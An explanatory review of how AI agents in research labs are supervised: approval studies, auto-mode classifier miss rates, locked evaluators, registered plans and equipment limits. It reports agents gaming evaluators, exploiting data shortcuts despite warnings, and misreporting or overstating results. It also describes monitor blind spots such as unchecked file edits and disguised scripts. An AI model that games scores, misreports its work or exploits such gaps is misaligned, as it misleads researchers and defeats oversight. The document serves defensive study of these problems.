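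The testers weren't guarding their own projects and lost nothing if a command destroyed the test environment. A researcher who sees a request to delete her only chromatograms has a much stronger reason to read it, so 13.6% may well understate how careful owners are, though the experiment can't show by how much. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, so we can learn little from them about actions that are dangerous only because of whose sample or file they affect. Anthropic reports no false alarms from this experiment for either judge.

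### People do better in some settings

People did far better in an experiment on everyday tasks, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

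A second group saw only the actions that a model had passed on. The model passed on all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven that the task required, but the participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

The wording of the prompts probably contributed more to the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% than the small number of actions did. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that named the data, the recipient or the amount, and "read recent bank transactions" is easier to judge than a line of shell code. The day had only 18 actions, but that can't fully explain the gap because Anthropic's testers missed a lot early on.

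Not every approval was a mistake. In the model-assisted group, 84% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 30% let it announce the trip publicly. A user's approval is enough to authorise an action that affects only that user, but not one that affects a colleague's sample.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many who review an agent's code carefully are less careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than the others for six of the seven types, which is a bad sign for laboratories. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons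 of old and new code, were more careful with destructive commands and three other types of action, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

People seem to pay more attention to requests that look risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of 107 practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

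### Approval rates and harm in real use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure is weak evidence for that, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect judge would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests from real work that Trębacz and colleagues gave it. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they can be critical.

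Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

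Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the risk in an average session also depends on how many sessions the software flags:

severe harm per session = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with severe harm

Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. There would then be 6.3 flagged sessions with severe harm per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

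Users also chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every call by hand when a session touches production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm even if manual review works well. The comparison gives some reassurance that auto mode isn't causing many accidents, but it doesn't show that auto mode prevents them.

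### Why the classifier's miss rate ranges from about 6% to 81%

The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it had a 0.4% false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

The sample contains only 52 dangerous actions because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session, and an employee had to either refuse it at the time or flag it afterwards. It therefore leaves out any that nobody noticed. The small sample also makes the miss rate imprecise, since nine misses in 52 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

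Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. In later adversarial testing by an outside company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

An independent test produced a much worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files, varying how precisely each named its target. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", which covered job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, although both had that ticket number. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another model compared each with a list of permitted targets. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

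| | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it never checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The file edits explain part of the difference. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file in which the test environment kept its list of jobs or stored files. Auto mode allows most edits inside the project without running the classifier. On a real storage service, changing a local list would usually delete nothing, so the 81% partly reflects how the researchers built the test. But if an instrument reads its queue from a file in the project folder, an agent could change the queue the same way.

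Even without the file edits, the classifier missed 70%, probably because the test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A command to cancel one job looks routine whoever owns it, and the classifier could not look up the owner because it doesn't read most tool results. Ji and colleagues think the classifier relies on how broad a command is and seldom checks whether the target is authorised. The mix of tasks also affected the result, since removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses.

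None of these figures is auto mode's overall error rate, because the classifier is good at recognising commands that would be dangerous in almost any project but poor at telling one user's job from another's. Since the April test, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts about the user's code repositories, which may have helped with branches but wouldn't reveal who owns a job.

Vague requests also produce more dangerous actions for a judge to catch. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 prompts with no approval step. When the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the intended scope in 56% to 68% of runs. Requests with unclear targets led to the most damage. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system barely made the agents more reluctant to act.

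### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible beside a miss rate of 17%, but harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's earlier test to the full classifier and to its quick first stage alone:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Missed | False alarms |
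|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | About 8 | About 2 | About 40 |
| First stage alone | About 9 | About 1 | About 850 |

With both stages, only about one block in six stops something dangerous. In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

Here, 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996), or 17%, of the classifier's blocks are correct. If a tenth of the actions were dangerous, 96% of its blocks would be correct, but it would also let 170 dangerous actions through.

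The 40 false alarms do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The misses are more worrying. If the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. That may be acceptable for edits that version control can reverse, but not for injections that use up a sample.

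The base rate also matters when interpreting companies' reports of success. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms alone could therefore explain why about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block by auto mode, a figure Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is effective.

### What fixed rules catch

A fixed rule gives the same decision on identical requests, however many it has already checked. A gate with a limit of 30 measurements will refuse the 31st every time. Rules don't have to cause many false alarms, and the trapped-ion system's limits caused none in testing. But rules catch only the dangerous actions that someone foresaw and managed to express as a rule.

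Lists of forbidden commands are especially likely to miss dangerous actions. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examines 1,709 such lists and reports that, at every level of project popularity, more than 44% omitted commands that could do what the list was meant to prevent.

In Yan's experiment, participants could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but when "ask" rules applied, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Plain-language rules also need software to work out which tools they cover. When Yan tested a model on this task, it failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

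*Shall We Approve?* compares rules and models on the same tasks. One set contains 682 coding tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly does harm. In another set of 102 tasks, the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm:

| Judge | Careless execution | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
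| Rule-based checker | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Model that sees what the command did in a trial run | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The rule-based checker passes unclear cases to a model, so its results don't measure rules alone. Auto mode also ran in a different harness from the other judges. When the researchers replaced auto mode with their own judge in Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% and 6.9%, so most of the improvement remained.

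The rules and auto mode did about equally badly on hidden harm because neither had information about what the command would do. In one task, a script that supposedly checked a project's software dependencies also read a file of secrets and tried to send it out, which the command's name didn't reveal. Stricter judgement didn't solve the problem, because it also blocked harmless tools that looked identical to harmful ones from outside. The researchers' model blocked 62% of these harmless tools without the results of the trial run, but only 1% with the results. The information available therefore seems to matter more than whether a rule or a model makes the decision.

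### Which decisions suit which judge

Fixed rules suit limits that people can state in advance as names or numbers, such as permitted wells, a maximum volume or a read-only folder. They should also check ownership wherever a record exists, so that neither a researcher nor a model has to guess whose sample is in well D7 when the sample database lists the owner.

A model is suitable for checking the many routine actions that no rule anticipates, provided that someone can undo its mistakes. It recognises obvious danger much more reliably than the testers did, and does better still if it can see an action's effects before they become permanent.

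People should decide when the answer depends on what they meant or on whether a result is worth an irreplaceable sample. Some companies already divide the work roughly this way. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to forbid commands that delete whole folders and leave routine work to auto mode. One of the engineers personally checks the comments Claude drafts on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose which customers to present, so these examples show that the arrangement is workable but not how much harm it prevents.

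A laboratory can measure its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally planting a fake request that does nothing if someone approves it. It would need a fair number of these requests, because a researcher who correctly rejects all 20 of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

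## Does protecting the surrounding system protect the experiment itself?

An agent can ruin an experiment using only actions that a sandbox, a permission or a reviewer would allow. For example, if a researcher asks it to improve a model that predicts which reactions will work, it could train the model on the test data or change how the evaluation script calculates the score.

If a researcher finds out that an agent's result is wrong, she can throw it away, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good. This is an argument for putting the sandbox first. But if she doesn't find out, she may spend months and use up irreplaceable samples following up a false result. So it matters how often agents distort results, and whether anything short of redoing their work would prevent it. The best measurements come from machine-learning research, where experiments are easy to repeat and software can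 compare the score an agent reports with the true one.

In this research, the evaluator is the code and held-out data used to score a result. Held-out data are examples a model must not learn from, so that its score shows how well it handles new cases. An agent tampers with the evaluator if it changes how the score is calculated or reported. Held-out data leak if they influence the model.

### Why one lock isn't enough

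*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested protections against both problems on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and labelling the sentiment of sentences. The agents ran on TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, which have 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models. For each run, the software created a fresh folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data. It applied the agent's edits, trained and evaluated the model, and logged which files the process read.

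The researchers compared four conditions. With the evaluator locked, the software took the score from a clean copy outside the folder, though an agent could still edit its own copy. The other protection blocked any attempt to read test data during training. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of tampering in every run, while ordinary agents were free to improve the score as they liked. The table gives the share of runs in which tampering succeeded, which was the same for both models.

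| Condition | Attacker changed the score | Attacker used test data | Ordinary agents changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An experiment needs both a protected evaluation script and restricted access to the test answers. An unmodified script will correctly mark memorised answers as right, and an edited script can print 99% whatever the model predicts, even if the model has never had access to the answers.

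The zeros for ordinary agents follow from the design, because the software ignored their edited scripts. They show that the lock worked, but not whether the agents stopped trying. The log shows no ordinary agent reading test data during training, but it can miss files read by other processes that the training script starts.

It would be a mistake to read the 50% attempt rate as the chance that a typical agent tampers. Atinafu and Cohen used two agent designs in equal numbers, and the rate would be exactly 50% if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. If every run had instead had an independent 50% chance, 240 runs would split exactly in half about 5% of the time, and the runs for both models would do so about once in 380 tries. The difference between designs is therefore a likely explanation, but it is unproven because they don't report the two designs separately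 and 0.5 may be a rounded figure.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the ordinary agents by about 25% to 31%, while using both protections added only about 2% for a control that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation that active agents trigger. A mismatch between the reported and true scores isn't proof of tampering, because without protection the two differed in 11 of the control's 240 runs even though it made no edits.

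### What newer agents do with answers they can read

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 runs by six combinations of agent software and model, with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Ten of the 50 tasks came from MLE-Bench, a collection of data-science competitions, ten were mathematical optimisation problems, and the other 30 were open research questions based on recent papers. The agents ran in isolated containers, but the researchers deliberately left some rules unenforced. In the competition tasks, agents could read the test answers in a folder named "private", although their instructions prohibited using the answers to develop a method. All tasks stated a 24-hour limit, but a run could continue for 48 hours and use an extra graphics processor.

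Two AI agents then searched the record of each run for violations of research integrity. One proposed findings and the other, built on a different company's model, checked them. They reported 3,964 findings, and 299 of the 300 runs had at least one.

Most of these findings have nothing to do with authority. Two of the 14 types account for 57.6% of the total: misdescribing work that the agent really did, and overstating a result or hiding its limits. In one run, an agent combined several image models and tested how consistently its method selected each one. It later changed the combination without repeating the test, then reported that the chosen models had appeared in more than 90% of the trials, when only one of them had. This is poor science, but the agent had permission to write the report, and no gate could have checked that sentence against a rule.

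The types call for different remedies:

| What the agent does | Does it exceed its authority? | What could prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated limit on time, tools or data | Yes | Enforcing the limit outside the agent's reach |
| Secretly changes the supplied evaluator | Yes | Scoring from a clean copy |
| Lets test results shape the method | Only if the researcher ruled it out | Keeping the answers elsewhere and limiting attempts |
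| Changes the plan after seeing results | Yes, if the plan needed approval | A registered plan |
| Leaves out unfavourable results | Only if the plan requires them | Comparing the report with a complete log |
| Misdescribes or overstates its work | Usually not | The same comparison, by someone who knows the field |

The third row matters for interpreting Siow and colleagues' finding that agents exploited the test or gamed the evaluator in 88% of the MLE-Bench runs. Their definition includes repeatedly adjusting a method in response to test scores. They had given the agents a working evaluator to guide improvements, so some agents probably used it as intended. The figure doesn't measure how many agents opened the private folder, and the share that broke an explicit rule is probably lower.

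The rate for the competitions and mathematical problems together was 48.3%, so it must have been about 8% for the mathematical problems alone. The evaluator for those problems checks a construction directly, for example whether a set of circles fits in a rectangle. It contains no hidden answers for an agent to learn from, which probably explains most of the difference.

To test the detector, 17 researchers annotated 60 other runs by hand. Of its findings, 87.1% matched an annotation (its precision, P), and it found 83.3% of the annotated violations (its recall, R). The usual combined score is

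F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 85.2%

If the detector was as precise on the 300 runs, roughly 500 of its findings are wrong. These errors hardly affect the conclusion that almost every run had some fault, but there are too many of them for a laboratory to penalise an agent or discard a result based on the detector alone. The detector also often assigned a different type from the one the annotators chose, and F1 falls to 72.5% when the types have to match.

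Siow and colleagues also repeated 60 of the runs with a live monitor, which reported violations to the agent as it worked and kept the session open for a final review. The average number of violations left at the end fell by 36.8%, from 14.9 to 9.4. The total fell by 328, and invented citations, misused citations and misdescriptions accounted for 198 of that drop. An agent can correct these faults by rewriting a sentence, but if a method already reflects the test answers, rewriting the report doesn't make the test valid again. The monitor and the detector that counted the remaining violations used the same rubric and partly the same model, so the measured improvement might be smaller with a different judge.

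In eight of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the original. The monitor had missed 85% of the violations left in those eight runs, often because they were apparent only from the complete record.

### Shortcuts in the data

Preventing an agent from changing the evaluation files does not fix a test that rewards the wrong thing. NIST asks that an evaluation's tasks and scoring capture what the evaluator intends and also resist gaming. File permissions help only with resisting gaming.

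Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, made the evaluator fixed and read-only and put shortcuts in the data. In one task, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test set. The value that the agent has to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is a record's measured features, βᵀx is the part of the value that a model can learn from them, and bₑ is an offset shared by all records from source e. Suppose the sources are instruments and one reads 3 units high. An agent can average that instrument's training values to pick up the offset, then add it to its predictions for the same instrument's test records. This improves the public score but fails on a new instrument, whose offset is unknown. The researchers tested for this with a hidden set of records from new sources.

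In the second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training records. In the third, the labels are assigned at random, so an honest agent should report that it can't do better than chance.

Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning the submitted solution raised the public score without doing what the task intended. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is misleading because the agent logged no experiments in over half of its runs. Its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%. Across tasks, the rate was highest on the shared-source task, at 82.5%, and lowest on the coin-flip task, at 16.3%.

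Many of these runs probably didn't exceed the agent's authority. The basic instructions prohibited using the test answers except through the evaluator, but averaging an instrument's training values doesn't use them. The agent was told to get the lowest error, and it did. In half the runs, the prompt also warned against leakage, duplicates and shared sources. That warning made the shortcuts unauthorised, yet the rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used the shortcuts more often with the warning than without it.

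Six of the seven agents recognised the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, then submitted the solution anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain the result either. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave better, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on a warning in the prompt.

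### What a locked file leaves open

Locks seem to prevent crude tampering. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) ran each of seven agents five times on each of seven model-building tasks. They locked the evaluation script, calculated the official scores outside the agent's folder and audited the logs afterwards. Six of the 245 runs produced no valid score, none because of tampering. In three, the agent saved its model in a format that the locked script couldn't load. Two failed because of bugs in the agent's code, and in the last the agent refused to work on the files.

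Choosing the best of many test scores also distorts a result, and a read-only file doesn't prevent it. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, protect the evaluation files on eight research tasks, then report each agent's best test score from three rounds of up to 100 steps. They don't report how often agents tried to tamper. Suppose an agent tries 300 methods that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy p of 80%, on a test with n = 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about

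p + 2.9 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 83.6%

The extra 3.6 points are luck. Luck adds less when methods fail on the same examples, as real methods tend to, and when the test is larger. With 100,000 examples, it would add only about 0.4 points.

### Scoring from a clean copy

The two protections in RewardHackingAgents can be combined in a scoring service that the agent can use but not inspect. For the model that predicts reactions, it could work like this:

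1. The agent works with the training data and a practice set. The test answers stay on another machine, under an account it can't use.
2. The agent submits its code. The service copies the code into a fresh environment with the original training data and trains the model there, so changes to the agent's own data files have no effect.
3. The service gives the trained model the test inputs without the answers and collects its predictions.
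4. A separate program compares the predictions with the answers, returns the score and deducts one from a fixed number of submissions.

The separate program in the fourth step keeps the agent's code away from the answers. In 1GC-7RC, the locked script loads and runs the agent's model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took advantage of this by having the model average its predictions across each image and mirrored copies of it. This was within the rules and gave the highest average score on that task, but hostile code running in the same process might be able to search the computer's memory for the answers.

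Limiting submissions reduces the role of luck. In the earlier example, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high with five attempts, compared with 3.6 points with 300. The service should also let agents check their file format on dummy data without using up an attempt, since three runs in 1GC-7RC were lost because of a wrong format. Retraining a large model can be expensive. A service can avoid this by scoring the agent's saved model, but then it can't establish which data the agent trained it on.

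Keeping the scoring data out of agents' reach doesn't ensure that they follow the rules on using data. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program on a million flights that no agent could access. Ten of the 312 runs in their main study broke the data rules. Five trained on a labelled evaluation file meant only for checking progress, and five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict.

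The ten rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were calculated correctly. Training on the evaluation file gave a program more data from the same year as the hidden flights, so it may have become better at predicting them. But a researcher who picked the best of ten runs drawn at random from this study would have about a one in five chance of choosing one that broke the rules.

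Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these violations by tracing how each program used the data. They recommend putting the evaluation labels behind a scoring interface so that no program can train on them. Software can catch the other violation by putting the same flight in different batches and checking whether the prediction for that flight changes.

### Registering the plan before the results

Even if no one has tampered with an evaluator, someone still has to decide what it should measure. Researchers can settle this before they see the results by registering a plan, which is a record of how they will test a claim. The plan should state the question, the measure of success, the split between training and test data, the methods to compare, the rules for excluding data and the number of attempts. Storing a hash of the plan in a log that the agent can't alter lets reviewers check whether anyone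 has changed the plan since.

The scoring service should read its settings from the registered plan rather than the agent's folder. Suppose the plan for plate 7 sets the signal threshold at 3, and the agent changes its own script to use 5. The agent can explore the data with the new threshold, but the official result still uses 3, so the change is harmless and nobody has to approve every edit.

Plans sometimes have to change, for example because a detector turns out to be noisier than expected. The agent should be able to propose an amendment, but applying it should be a separate action that needs its own authorisation. The record should include:

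- the old and new values
- the reason for the change
- which results the agent and the approver had already seen
- who approved it

The third item matters most. Siow and colleagues count it as a violation if an agent changes a design after seeing results to favour the outcome, and they point out that disclosing the change doesn't make it pre-registered. Their rubric distinguishes this from fixing a demonstrated error. For example, if blank samples regularly produce signals above 3, the agent has a reason to raise the threshold regardless of which compounds that removes. When someone approves a change after seeing the results, the report should give the result under both the original and the changed design.

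### What these protections can't catch

An agent can follow a registered plan and still report selectively. If it tests 20 ineffective compounds at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the false positive will look convincing. The scoring service can count only official submissions. Unreported analyses that the agent runs on its practice data appear only in the agent's own logs.

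Another model can do some of this checking. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an inspection agent searches the logs and file changes after each run for edited grading scripts, leaked data and invented results. The researchers tested it by planting known kinds of cheating. An edited script is easier to find this way than a missing experiment, because to notice that an experiment is missing, the inspector has to work out what an honest report would have included.

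The hardest failure to notice is when the agent answers an easier question than the one the researcher asked. It might compare a new method only with a badly tuned rival, or choose a test that its method can't fail. If the agent writes this flaw into the plan, registering the plan preserves it. Siow and colleagues' rubric therefore includes two questions: does the experiment address the task itself or an easier substitute, and could the method lose a fair comparison? Someone who knows the subject should answer both before approving a plan, even if an agent drafted it.

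People also set easier questions by accident. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the agents' programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement. The instructions also said the data gave each flight's scheduled departure time, but it gave the actual time, which nobody would know when making a forecast. The comparison between agents was fair because they all had the same data, but the scores don't show how well anyone could predict a delay.

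## Can an experiment's limits be set before it starts?

A registered plan specifies how to judge a result, but a laboratory also needs limits on what the agent may do to get one. Software can block a 21st injection only if someone has already set the limit at 20. But researchers often change course when results arrive, and the best next step may be a measurement that nobody thought to permit.

Supporters of fixed limits argue that software can check them and that an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. Critics expect a fixed plan either to stop useful work or to become so loose that it permits almost anything. The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) gives the critics some support by pointing out that some scientific processes have to branch while they run, refine a result repeatedly or respond to outside events.

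Researchers in industry seem to want both repeatability and flexibility. For *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 experts at ten organisations, in fields from specialty chemicals to construction. The experts wanted repeatable computations for anything that entered the scientific record, but they also wanted to swap tools and try alternatives without rebuilding a rigid pipeline. One chemistry team distinguished "playing with a chatbot" from the work its organisation would rely on. All ten organisations came from the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the study's researchers work, so they may be keener on such software than most organisations.

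Two university laboratories have limited agents on real equipment in different ways. In the dye campaign at the University of Toronto, the researcher limited what the agent could measure and how often. At Duke University, the operators of a trapped-ion experiment limited what each device could do and let the agent write its own experiments.

### Toronto: limits on a campaign

The agent in the dye campaign drafted its own limits from the researcher's request. The software checked that the instrument could run the proposed method, then showed the draft to the researcher. She could approve or deny, as a single set, the objective, the measure of success, the wells, the instrument method, the injection volume and the number of injections. The agent could use the instrument only if she both approved the draft and switched on agent execution.

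Within these limits, the agent chose each well after reading the previous results, decided which measurements to repeat and could stop early if it had answered the question. Every injection still had to pass the four checks before it reached the instrument. The longest gap between the researcher's messages was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

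The 12 requests that the checks refused or deferred, about 2.6% of the agent's 465 tool calls, were of six types:

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had enabled execution |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on one experiment |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
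| The call repeated an identical one | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Paying twice for one measurement |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent changed what it did. It resubmitted the wells one at a time when another session held the instrument, and waited when the queue was full.

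All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was still setting up. None involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or a spent budget. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the checks can coordinate an agent with a shared instrument, but weaker evidence that they enforce the approved limits, because the agent never tried to exceed them.

Nobody has tested the emergency stop in a physical campaign either. It is meant to block new submissions and prevent new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. It doesn't interrupt an injection the instrument has already started. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work for a person to review.

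### How the budget affects the search

A direct edit to the campaign's record allowed ten extra injections, but the campaign didn't need them. Injections made outside the campaign, which didn't count towards its limit, had already covered 12 of the 28 wells. The original limit of 20 injections was enough for the remaining 16 wells, with four left for repeats.

The higher limit might have helped later. After the twentieth injection, the researcher asked the agent to retry the two failed wells, which the old limit wouldn't have allowed. The agent resubmitted one of them, but the service refused because someone was operating the instrument directly.

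Because every well was measured, the agent also never had to choose which wells to skip. To test that choice, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored measurement for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. No campaign with one or two injections found the best well, but two of the three with four injections did, and so did all 14 with eight or more. Eight wells chosen at random would include the best one 8/28, or 29%, of the time.

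A larger budget changed how the agent worked. With tight budgets, it picked wells that it expected to be informative and typically measured the best one around its seventh injection. With a budget of 28 injections, it went through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st. That result comes from a single simulated campaign and needs repeating. If it is confirmed, researchers shouldn't set a generous limit just to avoid having to change it later. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert choose the budget deliberately and state whether the aim is a quick answer or full coverage.

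Limits can also allow for some problems in advance. Each well in the dye screen contained a known amount of a second compound, called an internal standard, which gives a weak signal if the sample transfer failed. In the simulated campaigns, the agent had to treat an injection as invalid if this signal was below 340,000, retry the well once and, if that failed too, report it as unmeasurable. This rule lets the agent adjust its work without a new approval, but only for problems that someone expected.

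### Duke: limits on the apparatus

A trapped-ion experiment holds charged atoms in an electric field and controls them with lasers. Physicists have to calibrate it before taking useful data, for example by finding the right laser frequency and pulse length. Wang and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write the code for a sequence of calibrations. A filter checks each script before it runs. It first searches the script for forbidden kinds of code, such as commands to the host computer. It then simulates the script to list every operation the script would perform, and blocks the whole script if even one value is outside a device's limits. If everything passes, the filter issues a token and the control system runs the script.

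The operator doesn't have to predict which experiments the agent will write, because changing a script needs no new permission as long as every device stays within its range. For example, one early script cooled the ions in about 80 milliseconds by alternating two kinds of laser pulse. The operator asked for something faster, and the agent rewrote the script to use both lasers at once, which took 19 milliseconds.

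Some equipment is too dangerous to leave to numerical limits. The filter refuses any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. The agent can use some instruments that can't be simulated, including a waveform generator that cancels magnetic noise from the power lines, but a person has to issue a token first. One token can cover repeated use until someone revokes it.

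Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how their filter handles unknown devices. They say in the design description that it blocks any script that uses a device without configured limits and sends the script to a person. But in their list of the filter's boundaries, they say that channels the operator hasn't declared are out of scope and that the filter lets them through. Only the first rule refuses by default, so a laboratory that adopts the filter should test it in simulation with an undeclared device before relying on it.

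The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a test. If these were a random sample of a laboratory's scripts, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The filter doesn't use a language model to decide, so its decisions don't vary with how the agent describes its work. In adversarial tests, it enforced the configured limits on ordinary commands but didn't catch every deliberately disguised script.

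### Experiments that depend on a measurement

The 631 scripts were easy to approve because they all fixed every hardware operation before taking any measurement. Other experiments can't do this. In active reset, for example, the control system measures an ion and applies a correcting pulse only if the ion is in the wrong state.

Suppose a script counts the photons from an ion, then applies a weak pulse if the ion is dark and a strong one if it is bright. The simulator always returns a count of zero, so the simulated script applies only the weak pulse. The strong pulse could exceed the device's limit without appearing in the list of operations.

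Simulating every branch soon becomes impractical. If a script takes n measurements and each has two possible outcomes, the number of paths can reach

2ⁿ

Ten measurements with two possible outcomes each give 1,024 paths, and 20 give more than a million. A script that repeats a step until a measurement succeeds may have no fixed number of paths.

The filter therefore rejects scripts when it detects this kind of dependence, though a simple search of the code can't detect every case. This restriction didn't interfere with the laboratory's calibrations. In a laboratory that relied on active reset, however, automatic review couldn't approve much of the legitimate work, so the absence of false refusals among the 631 scripts is weak evidence of how well the filter would work there.

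The restriction applies only within a run. Between runs, the agent can read the results, write a new script and submit it for a new simulation. This cycle is fast enough for a chemist choosing the next well or a physicist repeating a scan, but not for a correction that must arrive within microseconds.

Another way to handle unpredictable branches is to enforce the limit while the equipment is running. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed framework for self-driving laboratories, would do this with a control barrier function. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C, and let h = 80 − T be the margin left at temperature T. The controller requires

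dh/dt ≥ −γh

The temperature may rise no faster than γ(80 − T), where T is the actual temperature in °C. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor can warm by 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, by 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C and not at all at 80 °C. If the agent requests too much heat, the controller applies the closest setting that satisfies the rule. Because the rule uses the actual temperature, it works the same way whichever branch of the experiment led to the request.

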